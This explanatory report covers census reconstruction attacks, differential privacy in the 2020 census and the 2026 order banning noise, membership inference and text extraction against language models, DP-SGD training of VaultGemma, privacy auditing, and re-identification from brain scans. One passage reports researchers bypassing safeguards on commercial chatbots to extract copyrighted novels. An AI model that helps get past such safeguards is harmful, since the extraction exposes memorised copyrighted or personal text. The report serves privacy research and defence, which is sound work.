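In 2022, the privacy researcher Paul Francis made the same guess using data from the new system, which was meant to stop the attack. Knowing only people's addresses, he could infer race and ethnicity with 75% precision for 98% of them. He argued that the Bureau was counting as a breach something census data are meant to show, namely who lives where, and he did not conclude that the new data were unsafe.

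Krishnamurty Muralidhar and Josep Domingo-Ferrer raised a different objection in 2023. They argued that finding one set of records that fits the tables proves little if many others fit too, and that a reconstructed record still has no name attached.

Abowd and colleagues answer this last point with their check for other solutions, which found none for 97 million people. They also say that the random-guessing estimate counts some real people several times. If a simulation invents five 30-year-old men in a block that has only one, all five count as matches, whereas in the Bureau's comparison each real record can match only once.

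Their more important answer to Francis is that a fair test of the attack should look at people who differ from their neighbours. In a block with nine white residents and one Asian resident, guessing "white" for everyone is right 90% of the time but wrong about the Asian resident, the only person whose answer a neighbour could not infer from the others. The researchers therefore took people whose race or ethnicity was not the most common in their block, who were the only person there of their sex and age group, and whose block had only one solution. The commercial databases contained 908,000 of them. The attack linked 587,000 and was correct for 95.4% of those. Guessing the most common value was right 3.3% of the time, and guessing in proportion to the block's population was right 20.9%.

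With accurate data about names and ages, the group grows to 3.4 million people. The attack linked 2.4 million of them, 2.3 million correctly. It could not link the rest because the swapped file had nobody of their sex and age group in their block. Swapping therefore protected fewer than a third of the group.

Travis Dick, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues replied independently in 2023 in *Confidence-ranked reconstruction of census microdata from published statistics*. Their program starts from random records and changes them until they fit the published statistics, then repeats this many times from different starting points. Records that turn up in most runs are more likely to be real, so an attacker can rank them and act on the most certain ones first. The top-ranked records were correct much more often than guesses by an attacker who knew the population the data came from but had not seen the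 statistics. Someone planning identity theft or a hate crime needs only a short list of near-certain names, and the national average accuracy does not measure how accurate that list is.

The critics were right that the national totals, which received most of the attention, do not measure harm. But their argument fails for people who are unusual where they live, because guesses about them are wrong and the tables expose them.

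Another doubt is whether race and ethnicity are secret, since neighbours can often see them. Abowd and colleagues reply that they used these answers only as an illustration, and that tables about households could reveal a same-sex marriage, an adopted child or an older person living alone. This is plausible, but Abowd and colleagues did not try to reconstruct household records. Desfontaines adds that the attack works on children, whose data American companies cannot legally sell.

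*Escalation of Commitment* (2024) disputes the Bureau's reasons for changing its method. The Bureau had said that advances in technology had weakened swapping, but the paper reconstructs the sex, age group, race and ethnicity of over 90% of the population with only a few tables and simple arithmetic, which required no new technology. According to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022), the Bureau's policy committee had already acknowledged when it approved the 2010 tables that "the problem of block population size and disclosure avoidance is real". But the ease of the reconstruction also weakens the case for publishing such tables again.

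### How the 2020 system works

The 2020 system first counts residents by age, race and other characteristics in the nation, each state, each county and so on down to each block. It then adds random whole numbers, drawn from a bell-shaped distribution, to these counts. It divides the privacy budget among the geographic levels and the tables, so some counts get more noise than others.

Some of the noisy counts are negative, and the counts for blocks do not add up to the count for their county. The system adjusts them from the top down. It first finds the non-negative whole numbers that best fit the noisy national counts. It does the same for the states, while requiring their counts to add up to the national counts, and continues down to the blocks. It then writes a file of artificial records from the result and makes the published tables from that file.

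The adjustment uses the noisy counts instead of the raw answers, so on its own it does not weaken the guarantee. But the Bureau also publishes each state's total population and each block's number of housing units without noise, and the guarantee does not cover what those exact figures reveal.

For the first detailed tables, which states use to redraw voting districts, the Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 in June 2021, with δ at one in ten billion. The data on people accounted for 17.14 of the total ε and the data on housing for 2.47. An ε of 17.14 allows the probability of a result to change by a factor of 28 million, so that limit alone guarantees almost no privacy.

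The budget for people is equivalent to ρ = 2.56, and ρ gives a tighter limit because the noise is close to a bell curve. An attacker who knows every other record in the country and must choose between two equally likely versions of the last one can be right at most about 87% of the time, by the same reasoning as for the 10,000 noisy counts earlier. This limit is loose, and later tables from the same census used up more of the budget.

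In practice, the system stopped the Bureau's own attack. Abowd and colleagues applied the system and two versions of swapping to the 2010 answers, then repeated the attack. The last column of the table covers the unusual people described above who appear in the commercial databases.

| Protection | Rebuilt records that match a real one | Links that are right for unusual people |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping as used in 2010 | 91.9% | 95.4% |
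| Swapping 5% of households | 91.1% | 98.2% |
| Swapping 50% of households | 62.6% | 76.4% |
| The 2020 system | 36.6% | 21.7% |

With the 2020 system, the attack was about as accurate as guessing in proportion to the block's population, and it linked 193,000 of these people, down from 587,000. Swapping half of all households made most statistics far less accurate than the 2020 system did, and the attacker was still right three times out of four.

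The researchers also tested suppression rules adapted from the 1980 census. These rules would have withheld up to 87.7% of the block-level redistricting tables. States need those tables after the census to combine blocks into new districts, which must have nearly equal populations.

### Where the errors come from

Christopher Kenny, Kosuke Imai and colleagues tested the system on redistricting in 2021, using trial data the Bureau had released with a total ε of 12.2. They found that it systematically undercounted people in precincts with a mix of races or parties, and that maps drawn from the data would probably break the rule that districts must have equal populations.

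The noise alone cannot produce such a pattern, because it is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, but the adjustment can. Suppose a county has 500 Asian residents, 50 in each of ten blocks, and 90 other blocks have none. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3, the noisy counts are still 50 and 0 on average, but many of the empty blocks have counts below zero. Suppose the adjustment then finds the closest non-negative counts, by least squares, that add up to 500. This means subtracting the same amount, here about 2.7, from every noisy count and replacing negative results with zero. Each populated block therefore loses about 2.7 people on average, and the 90 empty blocks together gain about 27.

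The real system is more complicated, but the cause of the bias is the same. The rule against negative numbers shifts people, in the published counts, from places where a group is numerous to places where it is rare. Publishing the noisy counts unadjusted would avoid this, but users would have to deal with negative populations and totals that don't match.

The adjustment also removes a lot of random error, because the more accurate counts for large areas correct those for small ones. In 2024 Kenny and colleagues found that the noisy counts were too inaccurate to use directly, especially for Hispanic and multiracial people, but that the finished tables were about as accurate as those made with swapping. Both methods' errors were generally no larger than the census's other errors, such as missed households, but could be substantial in places with few people.

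The Bureau had meanwhile raised ε from 12.2 to 19.61 to make the redistricting data more accurate. Abowd and colleagues cite a Bureau study by Tommy Wright and Kyle Irimata that found the final data fit for redistricting. They also reject another of Kenny's 2021 findings, that the new data still allow accurate predictions of a person's race. Such predictions, they argue, rely on data about the neighbourhood and would work without that person's answers.

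Republican officials in Alabama sued to stop the new system but eventually dropped the case, and states drew their districts from the data. In 2025 the law group America First Legal filed another lawsuit against the system, which a court ruled was too late, according to the NPR report *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, published by Michigan Public.

The Bureau planned to use the approach again for the 2030 census. A working group judged ten methods against seven principles, including whether the Bureau could measure disclosure risk and track it over time. According to the Census Bureau's *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*, the group chose to protect block population totals with noise that has a formal privacy guarantee. The Bureau has since marked that plan as out of date.

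### The order of June 2026

The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as Department Administrative Order 216-26, took effect on 4 June and applies to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis. The order forbids "noise infusion" in any statistical product, defining it as adding random values to certain entries in a dataset. Coarsening is the preferred method, and suppression is a last resort where the law prohibits coarsening or where coarsening would substantially defeat a product's accuracy or usability.

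The definition does not mention swapping or synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones), but the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* includes both in the ban. According to Hart (2026), in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*, Michael Lachanski, a deputy director, explained in August that swapping changes the values of confidential records. The ban therefore also rules out swapping, which the Bureau used from 1990 to 2010. The Bureau may still round numbers up or down at random, but not for the 2030 census.

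The Department's spokesperson, Kristen Eichamer, gave its main reason to NPR, saying that "indiscriminate use of noise infusion" had undermined confidence in its statistics. NPR asked for examples and received none. At a statistics conference in August, the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said the Bureau should "disseminate more or less what it's collected". Officials there also argued that noise is hard to explain to users, whereas anyone can see that a number is rounded or missing.

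A more persuasive argument for the order is that someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for confidentiality, and that accountable officials should do so. Nick Hart, who heads the Data Foundation, a research and advocacy group, said at the same conference that the Bureau's earlier choices of ε had been policy decisions presented as technical ones. This argument supports letting the Department set the balance, but it gives less support to banning a method. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that three audience members called the choice of method a technical one that belongs to the agency's experts. They also report that the officials offered anecdotes but no research in support of the change.

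Data users complain that the order came without public comment or expert review, and that it may not make the data more accurate. The Association of Public Data Users argues in its briefing *Explaining Department Administrative Order “Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products”* (2026) that modern methods often produce smaller errors than rounding. If a small ethnic group has three members in each of 100 blocks, rounding to the nearest ten gives 0 for every block, and the blocks add up to 0 instead of 300. With Laplace noise at ε = 0.5, the sum would typically be within about 28 of the truth. The Bureau could publish a separate total for the county, but not for every district that a state might later draw.

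Small places have the most to lose. APDU notes that 33 counties in Kansas have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, so even county tables could be hard to publish. Desfontaines predicts that future releases will be either useless compared with past ones or "incredibly unsafe". Abowd told NPR that most political mapmakers would probably find coarsened redistricting data unusable. According to APDU, even some critics of the 2020 system have opposed the order. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the agencies what evidence and expert advice the order was based on, according to Brookings' *What's the noise?*

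Jarosz and colleagues suspect another motive. Leaked plans for the 2030 census cite the order as a reason to stop collecting data on race and ethnicity. Proposals to remove those questions were open for public comment until 2 November, according to CTData (2026), a data organisation in Connecticut.

### What has happened since

The order first disrupted the American Community Survey, a yearly survey and the only source of local figures on most of its topics, such as income, commuting and health insurance. On 4 August the Bureau postponed the 2025 one-year results indefinitely. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, blamed the order in a letter to the Secretary of Commerce and asked him to resolve the problem.

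The Bureau released the results on 29 October. The main tables cover only places with at least 65,000 people, and a shorter supplementary set covers those with at least 20,000 (Census Bureau, 2026). Smaller places have only five-year figures, which combine answers from all five years. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it was working to release the figures for 2021 to 2025 in January 2027. Four of those five years will carry the old protections. Jarosz and colleagues report that the first five-year release without any added noise will be for 2029.

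The ban will change little for most economic indicators, which already relied on suppression. The Bureau is still looking for a replacement for the noise in *County Business Patterns*, its yearly count of local businesses. According to a Bureau simulation cited in Georgetown Center for Children and Families' *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026), only about 10% of the data now published in the *Quarterly Workforce Indicators* could appear without noise. The indicators rely on state unemployment insurance records, and agreements with about a dozen states require noise, so the Bureau will keep adding noise until it has renegotiated them.

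For the 2030 census, the Bureau plans to publish a demonstration product in mid-2027 that will include a simulated version of the unprotected census file, so that outsiders can measure the accuracy and privacy protection of what the Bureau proposes. Officials warned that the last redistricting data without noise were from 1980 and had less detail on race, no voting-age counts, and block figures for only some areas.

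### Whether coarse tables can still be reconstructed

Coarse tables can be open to reconstruction even when every number looks harmless. Suppose a village has 12 men and 12 women with some condition, and the Bureau rounds each count to the nearest 5. It publishes 10 men, 10 women and a total of 25. Each published 10 could stand for any count from 8 to 12, which gives 25 possible pairs. But a published total of 25 means the true total is at least 23, and only three pairs reach that: 11 and 12, 12 and 11, and 12 and 12. Each count must therefore be 11 or 12.

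Rounding counts to the nearest 5 changes each one by at most 2. For a town of 10,000 people, that is far below the reconstruction threshold of about 100, so enough varied tables would let an attacker recover most of a secret column. Random rounding has the same problem if its errors are as small.

Broader categories protect people differently, by removing equations that the attack can use. Abowd and colleagues first ran their attack with 32 tables and found a single solution for 82.9 million people. Two more tables on race raised this to 97.2 million. Dropping tables would lower the number, and publishing ages in ten-year groups or figures only for whole counties would lower it much further. If the Bureau goes far enough, the tables will no longer determine individual records. But exact counts can still expose someone who is alone in a category, and overlapping areas or age groups still allow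 differencing attacks.

The risk is also lower for the American Community Survey, which goes to a small sample of households each year. Outsiders usually do not know who answered it, so they cannot be sure that a rebuilt record belongs to the person they have in mind. The census covers almost everyone, so it lacks this protection. Redistricting also requires detailed counts for blocks, where reconstruction is easiest.

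The Bureau can test a proposed set of tables by checking how many blocks have only one solution, as its researchers did for 2010. Such a test covers only the attack and the tables that the tester thought of, so it cannot show what happens when an attacker adds a later survey or a better commercial database. With noise of known size, the Bureau could at least add up ρ over all its releases. Cook says the Bureau still interprets the confidentiality law as ruling out reconstruction, but Hart lists the method that will replace this accounting among the questions the Bureau has yet to answer.

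## Machine-learning models trained on personal data

Like a published census table, a published machine-learning model is computed from people's records. The model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training sets those numbers so that the formula fits a collection of examples. At each step, the training program takes a batch of examples and measures the model's error on them, called the loss. It then computes the gradient, a list of how a small change in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss.

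Each training example shifts the parameters towards values that fit it, much as each participant in a medical study shifts the published averages towards their own values. The training program is a mechanism, and the parameters are its output. Developers of open-weight models let anyone download the parameters. Others only let people send in questions, but each answer is calculated from the parameters, so it also depends on the training records.

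### Testing whether a model trained on a record

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, extended membership attacks from published averages to trained models. They attacked classifiers, which sort a record into one of several categories and give a probability for each. A classifier's predictions are usually more confident for records it was trained on, but an attacker does not know by how much. To find out, the researchers trained their own "shadow models" in the same way as the target, on records they had chosen. They then trained another program to predict from a model's probabilities whether it had been trained on a given record.

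They tested this attack on models that Google's and Amazon's commercial services had each trained on 10,000 shopping records. Its median accuracy in determining whether a record was in the training data was 94% against Google's service and 74% against Amazon's, where guessing would give 50%. On hospital discharge records from Texas, the accuracy was over 70%. As with the HIV clinic's records, knowing only that someone's record is in the data can reveal a diagnosis.

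Average accuracy can make an attack look much more dangerous than it is. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) tests the simplest attack on an image classifier trained on 25,000 pictures. The attack classifies a picture as a member of the training set if the model's loss on it is low, and it was right 60% of the time. But among the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where its guesses should have been most reliable, only 48% were members. The attack was good only at identifying non-members, since none of the 1% with the highest loss were members.

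The simple attack fails because a model has a low loss on easy pictures whether or not it trained on them. Carlini and colleagues' likelihood-ratio attack allows for this. The attacker trains many shadow models, some with the target picture and some without it, and fits a bell curve to the losses in each group. The score is the height of the curve for models trained with the picture, measured at the loss of the model under attack, divided by the height of the other curve at the same loss. Suppose the loss on a blurred photograph averages 1 for models trained with it and 2 for models trained without it, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in both groups. If the model under attack has a loss of 1.1, the ratio is about 600. An easy photograph might have a loss of 0.05 in both groups, so its ratio would be about 1, but the simple attack would have ranked it as more likely to be in the training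 data because its loss is lower.

When δ = 0, this is the ratio that ε limits.

Carlini and colleagues argue that researchers should judge attacks by the share of training-set members they identify at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about every user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first can harm anyone. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple attack on their classifier found no members. At low false-positive rates, their own attack found about ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

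False accusations also matter more when few candidates are members, as in the earlier search for 1,000 participants among a million people. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that when members are rare and the developer has used standard techniques to keep the model from fitting its training examples too closely, a much smaller share of the likelihood-ratio attack's accusations are correct. The few records ranked most likely to be members also changed from run to run, although the overall ranking remained informative.

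### Membership tests on language models

A large language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, from enormous amounts of text. The likelihood-ratio attack is hard to run on such a model because training even one shadow model of the same size can be too expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran it on smaller language models, training more than 4,000 models with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters on text from the web.

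The researchers report each attack's AUC, the probability that it gives a random text from the training data a higher score than a random text from outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1. In the main tests, they matched the amount of text to each model's size, as developers usually do, and trained each model on it once. The highest AUC was 0.699, against a model with 85 million parameters, and the AUC against the model with a billion parameters was 0.553. Less typical training could help the attack. Against a model with 140 million parameters, the AUC was 0.753 after one pass through about 1 million texts, when the matched amount was about 7 million. Against a model that went through its text ten times, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the last.

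The attack's most confident guesses were not very reliable either. The researchers scored the roughly 7 million texts that one model had trained on, along with an equal number that it had not. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 713 were from the training set. At that threshold, the true-positive rate was about 2.5 times the false-positive rate, which even a mechanism with ε = 0.91 would allow. Ordinary training could still have a large ε, because ε has to cover the most exposed text that anyone could add.

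For larger models, researchers mostly use tests that need less computation. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion parameters whose training text is public. The best average AUC was 0.68. Two tests reached it, including one of the oldest and simplest, which compares the model's loss on a text with how much a file-compression program can shrink the text.

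Some earlier studies had reported an AUC of about 0.8, but in those studies the texts used in training were older than the texts that weren't, so a test could score well by picking up differences in date. Shi and colleagues matched the two groups in vocabulary, and in date and quality where they could, until a program given only the words could not tell them apart. Without this matching, the AUC of some tests moved by as much as 0.42, sometimes up and sometimes down.

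Their average also combines very different results for different kinds of text. The more effective tests had an average AUC of 0.62 on ordinary web pages but 0.88 on GSM8K, a published set of school maths problems. On the newest 32-billion-parameter model they tried, five of these tests averaged 0.99 on the maths problems. Repetition does not explain the gap, because the web pages appeared nine times each in the training data and the maths problems only six.

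A web page that appears once among billions in a model's training data is hard to detect. Patient records are probably easier to detect when a hospital trains a model many times over on a few thousand of them in a uniform format, so the weak results of attacks on web text should not reassure the hospital.

### When a model repeats its training text

Researchers also attack language models by extraction, which means getting them to reproduce text they trained on. They usually give the model the first 50 tokens of a training passage and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. A match is unlikely to be chance, because even a model that gave each correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only 0.5% of the time.

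*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) reports these probabilities for 200 books and 14 models. It counts a passage as extractable if the model would produce it at least once in a thousand attempts. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely. It produced nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel from a prompt of a few words.

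Companies that sell access to their models add safeguards against this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered 76.8% of the same novel from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 by simply asking the models to continue the text. After bypassing the safeguards on two other models, they recovered 95.8% from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Most of their experiments on 11 copyrighted books recovered 10% or less. A famous novel exists online in many copies and quotations, which makes memorisation more likely, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a model would repeat one person's email.

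A text that a membership attack correctly identifies as training data can still be hard to extract from the model. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that their attack had correctly identified, and even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Writers who sue AI companies may want to use a membership inference attack to prove that a model trained on their work. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das et al., 2024) argues that this can't work, because nobody can measure how often the test would falsely accuse a company. Measuring that would require training the same model again without the disputed text. Comparing the model's output on the disputed text with its output on similar texts does not solve the problem. Suppose J.K. Rowling had drawn her hero's name at random from a list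 that also included "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on the novels would still assign a higher probability to "Harry Potter", because its training data would include reviews and fan pages that mention him.

Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim output as proof that a model was trained on the passage. Over 50 tokens, a text could usually continue in an enormous number of ways, so a model that had never seen the passage would almost certainly produce something else.

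A model can sometimes complete a passage even when its training data contains no exact copy of it. In an experiment in *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers took 1,000 sequences that a model had memorised, deleted every exact copy from the training data and trained the model again. The new model still completed a significant fraction of them. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) reports that a model with 32 billion parameters completed 1.6% of a set of Python functions almost word for word, compared with 1.2% for a reference model.

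These results weaken the argument more for short or predictable text than for other text. Many of the sequences that models complete in this way are software licences and other boilerplate, which circulate in slightly different versions, and the test in *Train Once, Answer All* asked for only 25 tokens. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) accepts that short matches may be coincidence but calls a sufficiently long one "overwhelming evidence" of memorisation. A match also isn't evidence of memorisation if the prompt supplied the text, because, as *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) points out, a capable model will repeat any passage on request, whether or not it trained on it.

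Even a long match between a model's output and a text shows only that the text reached the model somehow, perhaps through someone else's quotation. It doesn't show that the developer used a particular file. This distinction matters in a lawsuit, but hardly at all to a person whose home address the model prints. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) notes that failing to extract a text doesn't prove the model lacks it, because a model can hold text that nobody has found a way to extract.

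Zhang and colleagues suggest a cleaner way for authors to prove that a model was trained on their work, if they prepare in advance. A news publisher could hide a random nine-digit number in each article, then test whether a model assigns the real number a higher probability than 99% of the numbers the publisher might have drawn. The chance of falsely accusing a model that was not trained on the article is 1%.

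### Adding noise during training

Developers can limit both attacks by training the model with differential privacy. The standard method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD), which Martín Abadi and colleagues described in 2016.

1. The program picks a batch by including each training example at random, with the same small probability.
2. It computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch and clips it, shrinking any gradient whose length exceeds a limit *C*. Adding or removing one example can then change the sum of the gradients by a length of at most *C*.
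3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds normal noise with standard deviation *σC* to each number in the sum. It divides the result by the batch size and uses it to update the parameters.
4. It adds the step's privacy cost to a running total, since every step is another release from the same data.

The final model is a calculation on these noisy sums, so nothing that anyone does with it can weaken the guarantee.

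VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model that Google released in September 2025, illustrates how much computing each training step requires. According to its developers' report, *VaultGemma* (2025), training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's specialised chips. The training text contained 13 trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences of 1,024 tokens each.

Random sampling produces batches of varying size, which slows down the hardware. VaultGemma's developers padded small batches and trimmed large ones, and the padding added less than 2% to the computation. Sampling greatly strengthens the privacy guarantee, because an attacker does not know which steps used a given sequence. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences, so a sequence had about a 1 in 24,500 chance of being in any one batch, and training used it about four times on average. If an attacker knew which four steps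 those were, the formulas for normal noise given earlier would put ε at about 27, but because the steps are unknown, the developers could prove a limit of 2.

Clipping slows training because it requires a separate gradient for each example, whereas ordinary training needs only the average gradient of a batch. It also reduces how much the model learns, because it shrinks the longest gradients. These tend to come from the examples that the model gets most wrong, which are often the ones it could learn the most from.

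The noise is the largest drawback, because it affects every parameter. With a billion parameters and VaultGemma's *σ* of 0.61, the noise in each step has a total length of about 19,400 × *C*. Even if all its gradients pointed the same way, a batch of 4,096 sequences could contribute a length of at most 4,096 × *C*, about a fifth of the length of the noise. VaultGemma's batch could contribute up to 518,000 × *C*, about 27 times the length of the noise. Private training therefore needs very large batches. VaultGemma's developers shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens to make such large batches practical.

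Accounting takes little computing, but it forces a choice. Every additional step requires more noise, larger batches or a larger ε.

### What VaultGemma achieved

VaultGemma's guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 with δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit of privacy is one sequence of 1,024 tokens, roughly 750 words. An attacker who starts out 50% certain that a sequence was in the training data can become at most about 88% certain. The δ is slightly more than one divided by the number of sequences, although the usual advice is to set it far lower. The high δ matters less here than it would for a mechanism that might publish a whole record by accident, because with normally distributed noise the privacy loss exceeds ε only by small amounts.

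Training with differential privacy made VaultGemma a much weaker model. The table compares it with Gemma 3 1B, a Google model of the same size trained without differential privacy, and with GPT-2, OpenAI's model from 2019. The last row comes from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026).

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
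| Choosing the likeliest continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |
| Factual accuracy when writing on science topics | 39.5% | 50.4% | 39.1% |

VaultGemma's developers say that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary models from roughly five years earlier. The gap is widest on trivia, as one would expect, because the noise added during training hides facts that appear in only a few sequences along with secrets that do.

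The developers also ran the 50-token extraction test on VaultGemma, using about a million training passages. They detected no memorisation, whereas every other Gemma model showed some. VaultGemma being a weaker model may explain part of the difference, but Gemma 2, which has the same training text and older recipe, did memorise a measurable share of the passages.

### One sequence is not one person

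A person who wrote a hundred blog posts may have contributed a hundred sequences or more, and VaultGemma's guarantee protects each one separately. For 100 sequences the combined ε is 200, which gives no meaningful guarantee. The same problem arises when a clinic protects each visit instead of each patient. The developers also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit. If a one-page document has seven copies, the guarantee allows its presence to change the probability of any result by a factor of up to e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million. Protecting a person's own sequences also doesn't cover what other people wrote about her.

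A model may leak far less than these limits allow, and the extraction test suggests that this is true for most text. But the test measured whether passages could be extracted, not what a model reveals about someone who appears in many of them.

In principle, developers can make the person the unit of privacy by combining all of one person's text before clipping. This works for a phone keyboard or a hospital, where the developer knows whose data is whose. Text collected from the web often has no reliable author, and a page may describe several people who did not write it. VaultGemma's developers also split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together, so the model's unit of privacy does not correspond to a single document either.

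### Private fine-tuning of a public model

A less demanding approach is to start from a model already trained on public web text and use DP-SGD only for fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on the sensitive data. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes this method for a tool that suggests code to programmers.

VaultGemma's developers, citing Florian Tramèr and colleagues, object that pre-training a model on public web data and then fine-tuning it with differential privacy can create a false sense of security. The web contains personal details that people never meant to publish, or that others posted about them. The model may memorise these during pre-training, and private fine-tuning does not erase them. The risk is greatest for open-weight models, because attackers can examine the parameters for as long as they like.

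The objection applies more to the label than to the method. If a hospital privately fine-tunes a public model on notes that have never been online, the guarantee for those notes is just as strong as if the hospital had trained a model from scratch, and the model is likely to be much better. Patients are misled only if the hospital calls the whole model private, rather than saying that the guarantee covers their notes but not the data the original developer collected. VaultGemma needs a small caveat of this kind too, because its developers reused a tokeniser (the program that splits text into tokens) that they had built without differential privacy.

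### Auditing a training program

A privacy proof applies to the method on paper, which the code may not follow correctly. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization in Auditing Differentially Private ML* (2023) cites several published algorithms whose creators had miscalculated the privacy guarantee. The audits described earlier, which turn an attack's error rates into a lower bound on the true ε, can catch such errors. In the procedure set out in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026), the auditor chooses an unusual record, called a canary, and trains the model many times, tossing a coin each time to decide whether to include it. An attack then guesses from each trained model whether the canary was included, and the auditor accounts for chance when calculating the bound.

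In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues audited a new training method that seemed to beat earlier ones by a factor of 30. A model trained with it recognised handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy at a claimed ε of 0.21. Their canary was a picture of a digit with the wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in one corner. They trained 100,000 models with the canary and 100,000 without it, and guessed that a model had been trained on the canary if its loss on that picture was below 2.64.

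The attack correctly flagged 4,922 models and wrongly flagged 174, a ratio of about 28. If ε were really 0.21, the ratio could be at most about 1.23. Even with a very cautious margin for chance, the true ε had to be above 2.79.

The cause was that the program averaged the loss over each batch of 4,096 pictures before clipping, which divided every picture's gradient by 4,096. It then clipped these small gradients to the limit *C*, so one picture could still change the result by as much as *C*. But the program set its noise as if one picture could change the result by only *C*/4,096, so the noise was 4,096 times too small. The method's creators acknowledged the error and began adding the missing noise, which makes the model much less accurate. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two other programs with very similar mistakes.

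Training about 1,000 models would have been enough to expose the false claim, and would have taken one graphics processor an estimated eight hours. Training that many copies of a model like VaultGemma is infeasible, because a single run occupies 2,048 chips. *Unleashing the Power of Randomization* proposes planting many random canaries in each run, so that every model provides many observations. Audits then need less computation, but the resulting lower bound on ε may still be well below the true value. VaultGemma's developers report their extraction test but no audit of this kind, so outsiders who rely on ε = 2 are trusting that both the proof and the code are correct.

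## What neural recordings reveal about a person

Reconstruction and membership attacks start from an output that a curator computed from many people's records, such as a table or a trained model. With recordings of brain activity, the attacker often already has one person's recording and wants to know whose it is or what it reveals about them.

Three kinds of recording matter most here. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures tiny voltages through electrodes on the scalp, usually more than a hundred times a second. It catches changes within milliseconds, but the skull weakens the signal and makes its source in the brain hard to locate. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks blood oxygen, which changes where the brain is active. It can locate activity to within a few millimetres, but blood responds over several seconds, and the person has to lie still in a scanner. Electrodes inside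 the brain can record individual cells, but implanting them requires surgery.

Hospitals use EEG to diagnose epilepsy and fMRI to plan operations. Research projects such as the Human Connectome Project publish large collections of scans without names. Emotiv and NeuroSky sell EEG headsets to the public, and companies such as Neuralink collect signals from patients testing their implants. In *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) use "neural data" to mean both the recordings and whatever a system derives from them, including decoded outputs and long-term profiles.

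A phone asks its owner before an app can use the microphone. But *BrainPhone* (Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues, 2026) points out that once the owner has paired an EEG headset, an app can read the raw signal without asking again.

### Recognising a person

In 2015 Emily Finn of Yale University and her colleagues showed that fMRI can identify people. They divided the brains of 126 healthy young adults into 268 regions and measured how closely the activity in every pair of regions rose and fell together. This gave each scan a profile of almost 36,000 numbers. They then identified the person in a scan from another session by finding the most similar profile. According to Scientific American, this method was 94% accurate, or 99% when the researchers used only a network of regions involved in focusing attention. A random guess would be right less than 1% of the time.

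An attacker needs only a small part of a person's brain connectivity profile to identify them. In Byrge and Kennedy's *High-accuracy individual identification using a "thin slice" of the functional connectome* (2019), as few as 40 of 64,620 connections were enough to identify people in a collection of about 3,300 scans. Ten perfectly reliable yes-or-no facts can tell 1,000 people apart, so it is plausible that 40 noisy measurements would be enough. No particular connections were necessary, so a publisher cannot prevent identification by deleting the most revealing ones.

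*De-anonymization Attacks on Neuroimaging Datasets* (Ravindra and Grama, 2019) describes an attack that an imaging centre could carry out. The centre has scans with patients' names attached, and could match them to scans in a public research dataset without names. It would then learn what the dataset records about those patients, which may include diagnoses and genetic data. Sweeney identified Governor Weld's medical records in the same way, by matching his birth date, sex and ZIP code.

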